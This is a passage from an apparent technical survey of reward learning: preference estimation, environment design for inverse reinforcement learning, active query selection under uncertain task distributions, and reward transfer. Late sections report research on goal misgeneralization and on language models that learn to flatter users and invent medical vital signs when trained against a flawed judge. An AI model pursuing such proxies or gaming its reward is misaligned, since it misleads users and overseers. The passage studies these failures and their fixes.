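The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value between the two policies across all rewards in the feasible set, and returns the midpoint. The worst-case error is half the distance between these two extremes.

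At the swapped junction, suppose the robot knows only that the left trip was worth 1 more than the right trip before the swap, and that every reward lies between −2 and 2. After the swap, the left trip could be worth anything from 7 less to 7 more than the right one, so the midpoint estimate of 0 could be off by as much as 7. The robot's old answers are therefore useless for choosing a direction here, and it should ask again if it can.

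Lazzati and Metelli's own experiment had a similar result. A simulated person had hidden preferences about three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm received six pieces of evidence, including demonstrations and comparisons. The true difference in value between two policies was 0.39. The feasible set allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the evidence did not establish which policy the person preferred.

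The worst case can be a poor guide if it is very unlikely. A system with a posterior could average over the possibilities instead, but Lazzati and Metelli assume that no such probabilities are available. Their method works best when the system knows how it will use the reward. If it doesn't, it can look for a reward near the centre of the feasible set, which limits how far it can be from the true reward. However, this central reward may not fit the answers.

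In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) resolve the ambiguity by having the designer assume the average reward of some reference behaviour in every state, such as a reward of zero for giving a patient no treatment. Exactly one reward then fits the expert's policy. At the junction, setting the rewards for going right and for leaving either place to zero would give the correct reward of 1 for going left. If the assumed values are wrong, the method can't correct them.

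The remaining error comes from limited data. The simple, two-stage method estimates the reward from the source environment, then uses it to plan in the target environment. Hao and colleagues compare this with a coupled estimator, which solves the equations for both environments together. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment affect both methods. But in the two-stage method, any error in solving the source equations also carries over directly to the target reward. The coupled method removes this effect, except for smaller, second-order terms.

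Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The source data came from 2,500 simulated patients treated by an expert. The target environment had different dynamics and a different discount factor, and its data came from 25,000 patients but contained no rewards. The temperature in the table sets how random the target policy is meant to be.

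| Target temperature | Squared error in state values, two-stage | Squared error in state values, coupled | Regret, two-stage | Regret, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling reduced the error in the estimated values by 87 to 92 per cent, but regret fell by only 1 to 4 per cent. It therefore helps much more with predicting how well patients will do than with choosing their treatment.

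At a temperature of 0.05, a variant of the coupled method that starts from the two-stage solution and corrects it had a larger reward error than the two-stage method (18.62 against 5.63). Its regret was still 0.168, the same as the fully coupled method's. Both coupled methods need data from the target environment to finish estimating the reward. A system can collect demonstrations early, but it has to keep the original data and wait until it knows where it will act before it can finish the estimate.

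## Which environments should the questions be asked in?

Watching a person in a second environment can resolve uncertainty about their preferences that remains after the first, but only if the two environments differ in the right way. The environments are therefore worth choosing as carefully as the questions, at least when they are easy to change. Villin and colleagues give the example of a robotics laboratory, which can easily change an object's position, weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

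### Going where the learned reward would do worst

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a maze with three goals and some lava. The person walks to the nearest goal and avoids the lava. If the maze never changes, they go to the same goal every time, and the system never learns that they value the other two. If the way to the first goal is blocked, the person goes to a second, which shows that they value that one too.

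The system decides where to put the walls by looking at regret. For each maze it could build, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret over its posterior. It then builds the maze in which even that policy has the highest regret:

T* = argmax over T of min over π of E over r of [ V*(r, T) − V(π, r, T) ]

Here T is an environment, r is a reward drawn from the posterior, V* is the highest possible return and V is the return of policy π. If the highest regret is zero, optimizing the average reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment, whichever remaining candidate reward is true.

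With two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the system found all three goals and most of the lava. Three mazes with randomly placed walls were not enough, partly because some walls cut the person off from every goal. On another layout, even eight mazes with random walls did not reveal all three goals.

In the larger tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated robots and represented the reward with a neural network. This version of the method has no proper posterior, so it learns a separate reward from each environment it has already used. It then chooses the next environment by finding where its combined estimate looks worst when judged by those separate rewards. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the learned rewards were tested in ten environments with different walls, bodies or gravity. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

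| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Using several environments clearly helped on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but choosing them carefully was no better than choosing them at random. Random choice scored slightly higher on both tasks, though the differences are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, better than any learned reward, because the changes to the robot's body and to gravity barely affected how it should swim. Copying scored 22 or less on the other three tasks.

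The method also requires a lot of computation. The number of policies it trains grows with the square of the number of rounds, and a run on the simulated robots took between half a day and a full day. It has no guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs.

### Measuring what an environment can still teach

Villin and colleagues provide such a guarantee. In each round, their system picks an environment from a fixed list, observes an expert acting in it, and updates its estimate of the reward, which is linear in known features. The expert prefers better actions but chooses with a known amount of randomness. The aim is to minimize the highest regret across the environments on the list.

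The method describes each environment P by an information matrix, with one row and one column for each weight in the reward:

H_P = η E[ A(τ) A(τ)ᵀ ]

A(τ) has one entry per feature. Each entry adds up, over a demonstration τ, how much more of that feature the expert's actions led to than the expert's average choice in the same states would have. If every street out of a square leads to the same amount of grass, the owner's choice of street adds nothing to the entry for grass. The number η is larger when the expert chooses more consistently.

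This matrix measures how much a demonstration in P would reveal about each combination of weights. It also measures how much an error in that combination would change the best policy in P, and therefore how much harm the error would do. So if the robot's remaining uncertainty could make it perform badly in some town, a demonstration in that town will reduce that uncertainty.

To choose the next environment, the system adds up the matrices for all the demonstrations so far, which gives H, and calculates

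g(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H v)

where v is a combination of weights. A high g(P) means that P depends on some combination about which the system has little information. Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in P is at most about g(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment, so the system goes wherever g(P) is highest. Their experiments use a variant that takes all combinations into account instead of only the least certain one.

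Suppose the delivery robot can watch its owner in ten towns, nine with lawns and one with gravel, and each demonstration provides one unit of information about the local surface. If the robot visits the towns in turn, 100 demonstrations provide 90 units about grass and 10 about gravel. If it always goes where g(P) is highest, it collects 50 units about each. Expected regret is roughly proportional to one divided by the information, so the worst-case regret falls from 1/10 to 1/50.

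This rule depends only on the worst case, so the nine lawn towns get no more weight than one would. Minimizing the average loss over ten equally likely towns would again give gravel only about a quarter of the demonstrations. The list of environments therefore replaces an assumed task distribution, but it only specifies which tasks are possible.

### Two guarantees

The information matrix depends on the expert's behaviour, and so on the reward that the system is trying to learn. If the early estimate of that reward is poor, the system could misjudge which environments are informative. The method therefore starts with a warm-up that uses the environments in turn until the estimate is reliable.

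The first guarantee covers the environments on the list. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the regret in every one of them is at most of the order of

d* d_U / (nm)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent combinations of weights that the environments can reveal between them, and d* is a similar number adjusted for noise. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves this limit. The guarantee requires that the warm-up use no more than half the budget and that m not be too large.

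The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a system that always takes turns among the environments, the same analysis can guarantee only a limit in which the number of environments replaces d_U. In the example with ten towns and two surfaces, that limit is five times as high, which matches the ratio of 1/10 to 1/50.

The second guarantee covers any other environment, and adds a term that does not depend on n or m:

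d* d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P) B²

The quantity g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in the new environment depends on combinations of weights that no environment on the list can reveal. B is the largest possible size of the reward's weights. If none of the ten towns has mud, the robot can watch its owner for years and still not know whether to cross a muddy field. Only a longer or better list of environments can reduce this part of the error.

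An expert who slightly misunderstands the task adds another permanent error, because they teach the system the same misunderstanding in every environment. The learned reward will then transfer about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. If the system only misjudges how random the expert is, the extra loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so small misjudgements do little harm.

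### Ten random worlds

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. They built lists of ten worlds, using principal angles to control how well a reward learned in one would work in the others. In a "uniformly diverse" list, rewards transfer about equally badly between all pairs. In a mixed list, some worlds have much in common and others have little in common with the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method's reward in 1,000 unseen worlds. The table shows the worst-case loss across those worlds, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

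| How the system chose worlds | Mixed list | Uniformly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Most information left, no warm-up | 12.63 | 2.86 |
| Most information left, after a warm-up | 13.63 | 2.93 |
| Environment design | 16.52 | 3.32 |
| Taking turns | 19.59 | 3.15 |
| One fixed world | 24.36 | 18.18 |
| One fixed world, copying the policy | 20.01 | 15.05 |

On the mixed list, active choice reduced the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. It concentrated on the worlds from which rewards transferred well and on the most isolated world. On the uniformly diverse list, active choice was nearly the same as taking turns, and the methods that used several worlds differed little.

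The choice of list affected the loss more than the method of choosing environments from it. Even taking the environments on the uniformly diverse list in turn gave about a quarter of the lowest loss achieved with the mixed list, although the unseen worlds came from the same distribution. The second guarantee would lead us to expect this if the mixed lists covered less of the reward, but Villin and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss came from incomplete coverage.

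The bottom two rows show that, with demonstrations from only one world, copying the policy did better in unseen worlds than learning a reward and planning with it. The old argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore does not always hold. Copying would also have done better at the swapped junction, where going left was still the right choice.

The advantage of active choice in this test is an experimental finding that the theory did not predict. The first guarantee improves on the guarantee for taking turns only when the list has more environments than d_U. This list had only ten environments, while the rewards had 100 unknown numbers, one for each state and action, and a single environment can reveal about 80 combinations of them.

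The warm-up made results worse, as the first two rows show. On the mixed lists, using a third of the budget for it raised the worst-case loss by about 15 per cent, and using half raised it by less than 30 per cent. Taking turns throughout roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may not need a warm-up because it already starts with environments that cover new parts of the reward.

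They also tested a version that chooses every environment in advance, before seeing any demonstration. This would suit an expert available for one afternoon, with no time to compute between demonstrations. It calculates the information matrices as if the expert acted completely at random. On the mixed lists, the best such version had a loss of 12.64 in unseen worlds, almost the same as choosing step by step. But in the maze test that follows, it did worse than taking turns, probably because the best maze to show next depends on which goals the system has already found.

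### Why impossible mazes helped

The second test used lists of 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. Three squares held goals of different values, and the expert earned a reward for waiting on one. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that taking turns reached after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. These figures are for the mazes on the list, not for unseen ones.

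About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the system often chose them. These mazes do provide information, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all". The simulated expert always moves according to how good its options are. If it can't reach a goal and every open square is worth the same, it wanders evenly in all directions. If one of those squares had a reward of its own, the expert would spend more time there. Wandering evenly therefore shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable.

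That is a lot of information for a system that starts with none about any square. The reward has 245 unknown numbers, one for each of five actions in each of 49 squares, and almost all are zero. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and stays there, so its route reveals little about the rest of the grid.

A real person in a sealed maze would probably stop walking. A system that expected the person to wander evenly might then conclude that they liked the square where they stopped. The usefulness of impossible mazes therefore depends on how accurately the system models the expert, and in these experiments the simulated experts followed exactly the model that the system assumed.

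All the worlds were small enough to list every state, and the system had a correct model of how each one worked. The system must compute a separate policy for each environment, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose using the last layer of a neural network as the features, but they have not tested this.

### Inventing environments for comparisons

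A system that asks people to compare routes has even more freedom, because it can show the routes on a map of a town that need not exist. CRED, the method in the earlier delivery robot example, generates the environment and the two routes together.

The earlier example of two candidate owners, one who dislikes grass and one who treats it like paving, illustrates the benefit. The robot offers a paved route of 10 units and a short cut of 6 units, and only the surface of the short cut varies. If the short cut is also paved, both owners would make the same choice, so the answer provides no information. If half of the short cut is grass, as before, the answer provides 0.55 bits. If all of it is grass, an owner who dislikes grass will almost certainly go round, and the answer provides 0.95 bits.

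CRED searches for such changes in two nested steps.

1. It proposes an environment, such as a street map with particular surfaces.
2. It draws many sets of weights from its posterior and keeps a few that differ widely from one another.
3. For each set, it finds the best route in the proposed environment, as if those weights were the true ones.
4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these routes and records the highest.
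5. It uses the results so far to predict which other environments might score higher, tries one of those, and repeats.

When the search ends, the person sees the best pair it found. The prediction in step 5 comes from Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth curve to the scores already calculated and tries points where the curve is high or very uncertain.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on three tasks: landing a spacecraft in wind, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 on the landing task, 0.979 on the coffee task, and 0.906 on the delivery task. It did less well when they fixed the environment, or when they kept CRED's method of producing routes but picked environments at random.

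On the delivery task, though, the much simpler method of showing random routes in random environments did about as well as CRED. These routes did not have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of surfaces and lengths than sensible deliveries would.

The results with people were somewhat different. Twenty-five participants answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The table shows the median correlation with the intended reward and participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how easy it was to choose between the routes.

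| Method | Table task | Delivery task | Ease of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Random routes, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Routes based on the current best guess, one environment | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5 |

CRED's lead over random routes was statistically significant on the delivery task but not on the table task, the reverse of what the simulations would suggest. Simulated users can compare two aimless routes as accurately as two sensible ones. People apparently find aimless routes harder to compare, so a query that looks informative in a simulation may be less informative in practice.

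The researchers told participants which preference to express, such as to avoid moving the coffee over electronics or to avoid asphalt roads, so that there would be a correct reward to compare with. The study shows how well six answers can communicate a simple, known preference. People who are still working out what they want may answer less consistently.

CRED gathers information about all the weights and uses no task distribution. It may generate a town with brick streets to learn the weight on brick, even if the robot will never encounter any. The accuracy measure likewise counts errors across the whole grid of feature values, whether or not they would change a delivery. Tung and colleagues point out that the search could use other objectives. For example, a designer could score each generated town by how much the answer would reduce the expected loss in likely future towns, but the study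 did not test this.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

The best kind of question may depend on how many the person will answer. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how much different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible rewards. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the rewards down the most, because one good route implies that no alternative at any step was better. A comparison of two routes rules out only the rewards that rank them the other way.

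With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best because they can rank any two routes, including bad ones that nobody would demonstrate, whereas demonstrations show only what is best.

Since feedback from one environment leaves some of the reward undetermined, Larian and colleagues teach in two stages. The teacher first picks environments that each rule out rewards the others allow, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. On the same budget, this led to lower regret in unseen environments than spreading the teaching evenly. However, the teacher already knows the reward and can pick the examples that convey it best, while a system still learning what someone wants can't choose as well.

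### When the learner is part of the environment

A system can sometimes change a person's environment by behaving differently. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) treats a learner's choice of policy as equivalent to designing an environment for the human who works alongside it. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) applies the idea to opponents. A leader commits to a strategy, a follower responds, and the leader uses the responses to learn the follower's reward.

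They prove that observing responses to only one fixed strategy can leave the leader with a loss that no number of observations removes. If the leader varies its strategy, it can make the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, and no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case. Halving the loss takes four times as many observations, compared with twice as many under Villin and colleagues' first guarantee. In Villin and colleagues' setting, a small error in the learned reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. Here the leader uses the reward to predict someone else's response, and the limit on the loss is proportional to the error itself.

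Bergerault and colleagues used a simulation based on Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, in which rangers choose how to patrol 23 locations and poachers respond by choosing where to hunt. They learned the poachers' reward from up to 1,600 of these responses, then used it to plan patrols for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular areas. The plans for these new objectives were clearly better when the reward was learned from responses to varied patrols than from responses to a fixed expert strategy.

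The advantage was much smaller on the original objective. The strongest fixed-strategy method used observations of poachers responding to the best patrol for that objective, so it probably learned most of what was needed for it. The wider range of patrols was more useful once the rangers' priorities changed.

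## What does a wrong guess about future tasks cost?

When the designer gave grass a 90 per cent chance, the best plan was eight queries about grass and two about gravel. Suppose the designer had the towns backwards, and the true chance of grass is only 10 per cent. The robot still ends up with a variance of 1/9 for grass and 1/3 for gravel, but it now usually needs the number it knows less well. The expected loss is

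0.1 × 1/9 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.311

The even split would have lost 0.167. With the right guess, the robot would have asked two queries about grass and eight about gravel, and lost 0.133.

| Queries (grass, gravel) | Loss if grass has a 90% chance | Loss at 50% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.909 |
| 8, 2 | 0.133 | 0.222 | 0.311 |
| 7, 3 | 0.138 | 0.188 | 0.238 |
| 6, 4 | 0.149 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
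| 5, 5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

If p is the true chance of grass, the 8 and 2 split has an expected loss of p/9 + (1 − p)/3, which is below the even split's 1/6 only if p is above 75 per cent. Making all ten queries about grass gives an expected loss of p/11 + (1 − p), which is below 1/6 only if p is above about 92 per cent.

A small error in the guess adds little to the loss, but a large one can add much more. If the true chance is 80 per cent instead of 90, the 8 and 2 split loses 0.156, while the best plan loses 0.150. Compared with an even split, the 8 and 2 split loses 0.033 less if the guess is right but 0.144 more if it is reversed. A designer who thinks the guess must be either right or reversed should therefore be at least 81 per cent sure of it before preferring the 8 and 2 split.

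### A limit on the damage

There is a general limit on the loss from a wrong guess. Let p(t) be the true probability of task t, q(t) the assumed probability, and L(t) the loss in that task after the robot has asked its queries. Then

Σ p(t) L(t) = Σ [p(t)/q(t)] q(t) L(t) ≤ max [p(t)/q(t)] × Σ q(t) L(t)

Because losses are never negative, replacing every ratio of true to assumed probability with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. The true expected loss is therefore at most that largest ratio times the loss the designer expected.

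In the reversed case, the largest ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, for gravel, so the limit is 9 × 0.133 = 1.2. The actual loss is about a quarter of that. A robot that asked nothing would lose only 1, so the limit is useless here. The limit would be exact only if all the remaining loss were in the gravel task, but three-quarters of the loss the designer expected was in the grass task, which turned out to be rare.

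If the designer gave a task zero probability and it can occur, the ratio is infinite and the limit is uninformative. A different limit still applies if the loss on any task has a maximum, which is 1 in this example. The extra loss is then at most that maximum times the probability the designer assigned to the wrong tasks. In the reversed case, the total loss is therefore at most 0.133 + 0.8 = 0.933.

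Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, prove a related result for models that cannot represent the truth exactly. Their ratio compares how common each kind of case is in use with how common it is among the cases the system asks about. They assume that every possible query has some chance of being asked. The ratio multiplies both the error from having few answers and the model's own error, which more answers cannot remove.

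For example, suppose the owner's dislike of wet grass grows with the square of its wetness, but the robot assumes it is proportional to wetness. The true dislike is 1 at wetness 1 and 4 at wetness 2. A robot that asks only about wetness 2 will learn to multiply wetness by 2, so it will predict a dislike of 2 at wetness 1, twice the true figure. More questions at wetness 2 won't correct this error. In the grass-and-gravel example, where the model is correct, a large enough query budget makes up for any wrong guess, as long as the robot still asks some questions about each kind of ground.

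The two sources of error can also partly cancel, if the answers push the model in the opposite direction from its bias. Tang and colleagues built a rule that selects queries likely to have this effect, as well as queries that are informative and resemble the cases in use. In their experiments, it gave better predictions than rules that left out one or more of these aims.

### Hedging

A designer who doubts the guess can mix it with a uniform distribution. With equal weights, the chance of grass becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the best plan is six queries about grass and four about gravel. The loss is then 0.149 if the original guess was right, which is 0.015 more than with eight and two, and 0.194 if the guess was reversed, which is 0.117 less. This mixture also keeps the ratio in the general limit from exceeding 4 for any listed task, whatever the true probabilities are.

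Another approach is to list several task distributions that might be right and choose the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss across them. *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (Qing, Moss and Sachs, 2026) places this approach, which suits designers who know only a set of plausible distributions, at the opposite end of a scale from methods that need the exact distribution. Suppose the robot's designer is sure only that grass has at least an 80 per cent chance. The best plan by this measure is then 7 and 3. If the chance could be as low as 70 per cent, the best plan is 6 and 4, the same as for the half-and-half mixture. If it could be anything, the best plan is the even split.

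Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, apply the idea to a different guess, the designer's prior over what the experiment is meant to discover. They consider every prior within a set distance of that one, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much one distribution differs from another. They then choose the experiment with the highest worst-case information gain across these priors.

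Their example is a doctor choosing between two blood tests. Test A almost never misses the disease, but gives a false alarm for half of healthy patients. Test B is wrong about 18 per cent of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. If half the patients have the disease, both tests provide 0.31 bits of information about whether a patient has it. If the share with the disease could be anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, test A might provide as little as 0.23 bits, while test B would always provide at least 0.26, so a cautious doctor would choose test B.

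Go and Isaac used a distance of 0.2 in a simulated study of consumer preferences, and the best query under the robust measure differed from the best under ordinary information gain. If the guess is a 90 per cent chance of grass, the same distance would allow that chance to fall to about 67 per cent, and the best worst-case plan would again be 6 and 4. Go and Isaac have no general method for setting the distance, and doubt that a designer can usually work it out in advance.

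*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) also allows for mistakes about how the answers arise. It has to limit how wrong the model can be, because otherwise, in the worst case, the answers have nothing to do with what the system is meant to learn and every query is worthless. With that limit, the best response is partly to trust each answer less, by raising its probability to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. For the delivery robot, an α of 0.5 would make ten answers count as five.

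Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this on data that varied more than the model assumed. In a comparison of two groups, the typical error fell from 0.106 to 0.071 at the best setting of α. In a regression problem, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. Some of the improvement came from trusting the answers less, since the error also fell when the queries were random. They warn that designs of this kind may be too cautious, and leave open how to adjust α as answers come in.

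### Paying for tasks that never come

Critics of worst-case design object that it uses queries on tasks that may never arrive. The objection gets stronger as the list of tasks gets longer. Suppose there are ten kinds of ground and ten queries, and the designer gives grass a 91 per cent chance and each of the others 1 per cent. The worst-case plan uses one query on each kind, so the loss is 0.5 whichever ground comes up. The plan based on the designer's guess uses all ten on grass and has an expected loss of 0.173. It does better than the worst-case plan as long as the true chance of grass is above 55 per cent, so the designer's estimate would have to be far too high for the worst-case plan to be the better choice.

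Worst-case design also favours whatever is hardest to learn. If there are again two kinds of ground, but the error in the owner's answers about gravel has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the worst-case plan allots nine queries to gravel and one to grass. This leaves a loss of 0.5 in either town. An even split would leave a loss of 0.167 for grass and 0.643 for gravel. If the two towns are equally likely, the even split's average loss is 0.405, which is lower than the worst-case plan's 0.5.

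One reply is that the worst case need not cover every imaginable distribution. In the example with ten kinds of ground, a designer who is sure that grass has at least an 80 per cent chance can leave out the distributions that would justify using nine queries on other kinds of ground. The loss from guarding against a wrong guess also depends on the example. With two equally noisy kinds of ground, the loss from complete protection against a reversed guess is only 0.033.

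*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a different reply, based on how systems learn goals in training. It considers a system that could learn either the intended goal or a proxy for it, and that later faces more situations where the two conflict. Because training rarely finds the exact optimum, the paper studies policies that come close. It proves that a policy with nearly the highest expected value may still pursue the proxy, while one with nearly the lowest worst-case regret cannot. When conflicts are rare in training, handling them badly hardly changes the average. Similarly, a plan for choosing queries can neglect a rare task on which a mistake would lose a lot of value, and still look nearly optimal on average.

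### Experiments with an approximate guess

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* directly tests how much the guess matters when a system chooses its queries by EPIG. The test compares three levels of information about the images the system will have to classify: a correct sample of them, only the correct share of each digit, or only the pool of images available for labelling. At the middle level, the method uses the model's guess at which digit each pool image shows, then weights the image by comparing how common that digit should be with how common it is in the pool.

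In one version of the test, the digits 5 to 9 were ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, although all ten digits mattered equally in use. A system that treated the pool as its target gave each rare digit a probability of 1/55 instead of 1/10, a ratio of 5.5. EPIG still performed well with the pool as its target, as it had in the earlier test with 1s and 7s, where the ratio was 5.

Both tests were milder than a reversed guess. The largest ratio was 5.5 rather than 9. Also, what a network learns from one digit, such as how to recognize a curved stroke, can help with another, whereas the robot's answers about grass don't help with gravel or vice versa.

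*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for other methods. It studies shifts in the proportions of known groups, such as photographs of birds against typical and untypical backgrounds. If most training photographs show birds against typical backgrounds, a model can identify most of the birds from the background. It then fails when untypical photographs become common. Existing ways of choosing which examples to label, including choosing those the model is least certain about, did not reliably prevent this. The paper's method uses rough information about which group each photograph comes from. A designer who can't predict the proportions of future tasks may still be able to say which group each query belongs to.

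### Small average error, large regret

A learned reward that is accurate on typical cases can still lead to bad decisions, because a system that acts on it selects the cases that score highest, which may not be typical. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study this problem in language models trained to score well with an automated judge. Experts can check only a few outputs, and the method uses those checks to correct the judge before training starts.

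Suppose 1 per cent of a model's outputs are bad. The true reward is −1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, but the judge scores bad outputs +1 and good ones correctly. Over typical outputs, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. In the standard idealization, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × judge's reward) and rescales, where β is the strength of the training. At β = 1, bad outputs rise to 2.7 per cent. At β = 10, they make up more than 99 per cent. The damage occurs only if the judge overrates some rare outputs and training is strong enough to make them common.

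The paper proves a limit that resembles the earlier one:

regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var(h − r)

Here h is the true reward, r is the corrected judge's reward, and the variance is over the distribution that the experts' examples came from. C is the largest ratio of the probability that a trained model produces an output to the probability that the output is chosen for checking, where the model may be trained on r, h, or any blend of the two. If a trained model can produce an output that the experts had no chance of seeing, C is infinite.

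To keep C small, Dandapanthula and colleagues use envelope sampling. For each output, they find the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give it, then sample outputs to check in proportion to those probabilities. For the delivery robot, suppose there are only two plausible distributions, one with 90 per cent grass and the other with 90 per cent gravel. Grass and gravel each have a highest probability of 90 per cent, which rescales to 50 per cent, and the largest ratio falls from 9 to 1.8.

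They tested this on trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Before training, the model was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. Training it with a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised its error rate to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's typical answers left the error rate above 33 per cent, because 97 per cent of those answers were right. Using 256 labels from envelope sampling instead lowered it to 2.1 per cent.

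In a second test, a model wrote notes on medical consultations for a judge that rewarded completeness, including invented vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes. The share of the model's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent during training when the eight were typical notes, but fell to 1.0 per cent when they came from envelope sampling. Another language model, rather than a doctor, supplied the labels. The theory also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which a designer usually can't check.

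Sometimes a system can correct its guess as it goes. Qing and colleagues study cases where the distribution that matters depends on the function being learned. In chemistry, a molecule spends most of its time in low-energy arrangements, so predictions need to be most accurate there, but the researcher doesn't yet know the energies. Their method updates its target distribution after every measurement and gives extra weight to places where it is still uncertain. They prove that the error eventually disappears. The same approach could work for a robot that will mostly take the routes its owner likes, but it can't help predict which town the robot will be in, because the owner's tastes don't determine that.

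Old answers may also be reusable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies language models whose outputs drift away from the ones people compared as training proceeds. Periodically retraining the reward model, with more weight on comparisons that resemble the current outputs, improved summaries and chatbot responses without new human answers. Weighting can make a rare comparison count for more, but it can't help with a kind of output that nobody compared.

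### Tasks missing from the list

So far, the designer has listed every task and only the probabilities have been wrong. Now suppose the robot may also meet mud. It starts with a variance of 1 for mud, as it does for grass and gravel. The true chances are 45 per cent each for grass and gravel and 10 per cent for mud. The best plan is to ask four queries about grass, four about gravel and two about mud, which gives a loss of 0.213.

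If a designer lists mud but gives it only a 1 per cent chance, the robot will ask nothing about it, because the first mud query is worth asking only if the assumed chance is above 3.2 per cent. The robot then divides its queries evenly between grass and gravel, and loses 0.25. The plan and the loss are the same if the designer forgets mud entirely.

Hedging helps only the first designer. Mixing that designer's guess half and half with a uniform distribution over the three tasks raises the assumed chance of mud to 17 per cent and leads to the best plan. The second designer's uniform distribution covers only grass and gravel, so the robot still asks nothing about mud. Worst-case methods have the same gap. Go and Isaac, for example, exclude any distribution that gives weight to something the original guess ruled out. The method of Ellis and colleagues has it too, because the designer supplies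 the sample of behaviour from the place of use and may leave out muddy routes. Leaving out a task causes the same kind of error as a list of towns without mud, an error that no number of demonstrations could remove.

The owner may know of a kind of ground that the designer forgot, so the robot could use one of its ten queries to ask whether the list leaves any out. If the owner mentions mud, the robot can ask four queries each about grass and gravel and one about mud, which lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.23. If nothing is missing, having one less query for the listed kinds of ground raises the loss from 0.167 to 0.183. With these numbers, the question is worth asking if there is at least a 45 per cent chance that the list is incomplete in this way.

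## Do preferences learned once hold up when they are reused?

In Ellis and colleagues' simulated tests, the system knew the relevant features in advance. When a neural network has to learn those features from a limited set of answers, only experiments can show how well the reward works when it is reused. Researchers have run such experiments on robots and language models. Governments have also reused people's stated preferences for decades, and economists have checked some of the results.

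### A new learner in the same environment

The mildest form of reuse keeps the environment and changes only the agent. The usual method for learning from comparisons trains an agent and a reward model together. A person compares clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model updates, and the agent trains on the updated reward. Researchers normally report how well that agent behaves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward model and trained new agents on it from scratch.

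One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons answered by a program that knew the true reward. They varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. With the same number of comparisons, more practice made the original agent better but the new agents worse.

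The likely reason, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that a well-practised agent mostly runs well, so the person compares good clips with other good clips. The reward model would then learn little about the difference between falling over and a clumsy first step, which a new agent needs in order to improve. Extra practice did not cause this harm in a small one-room grid.

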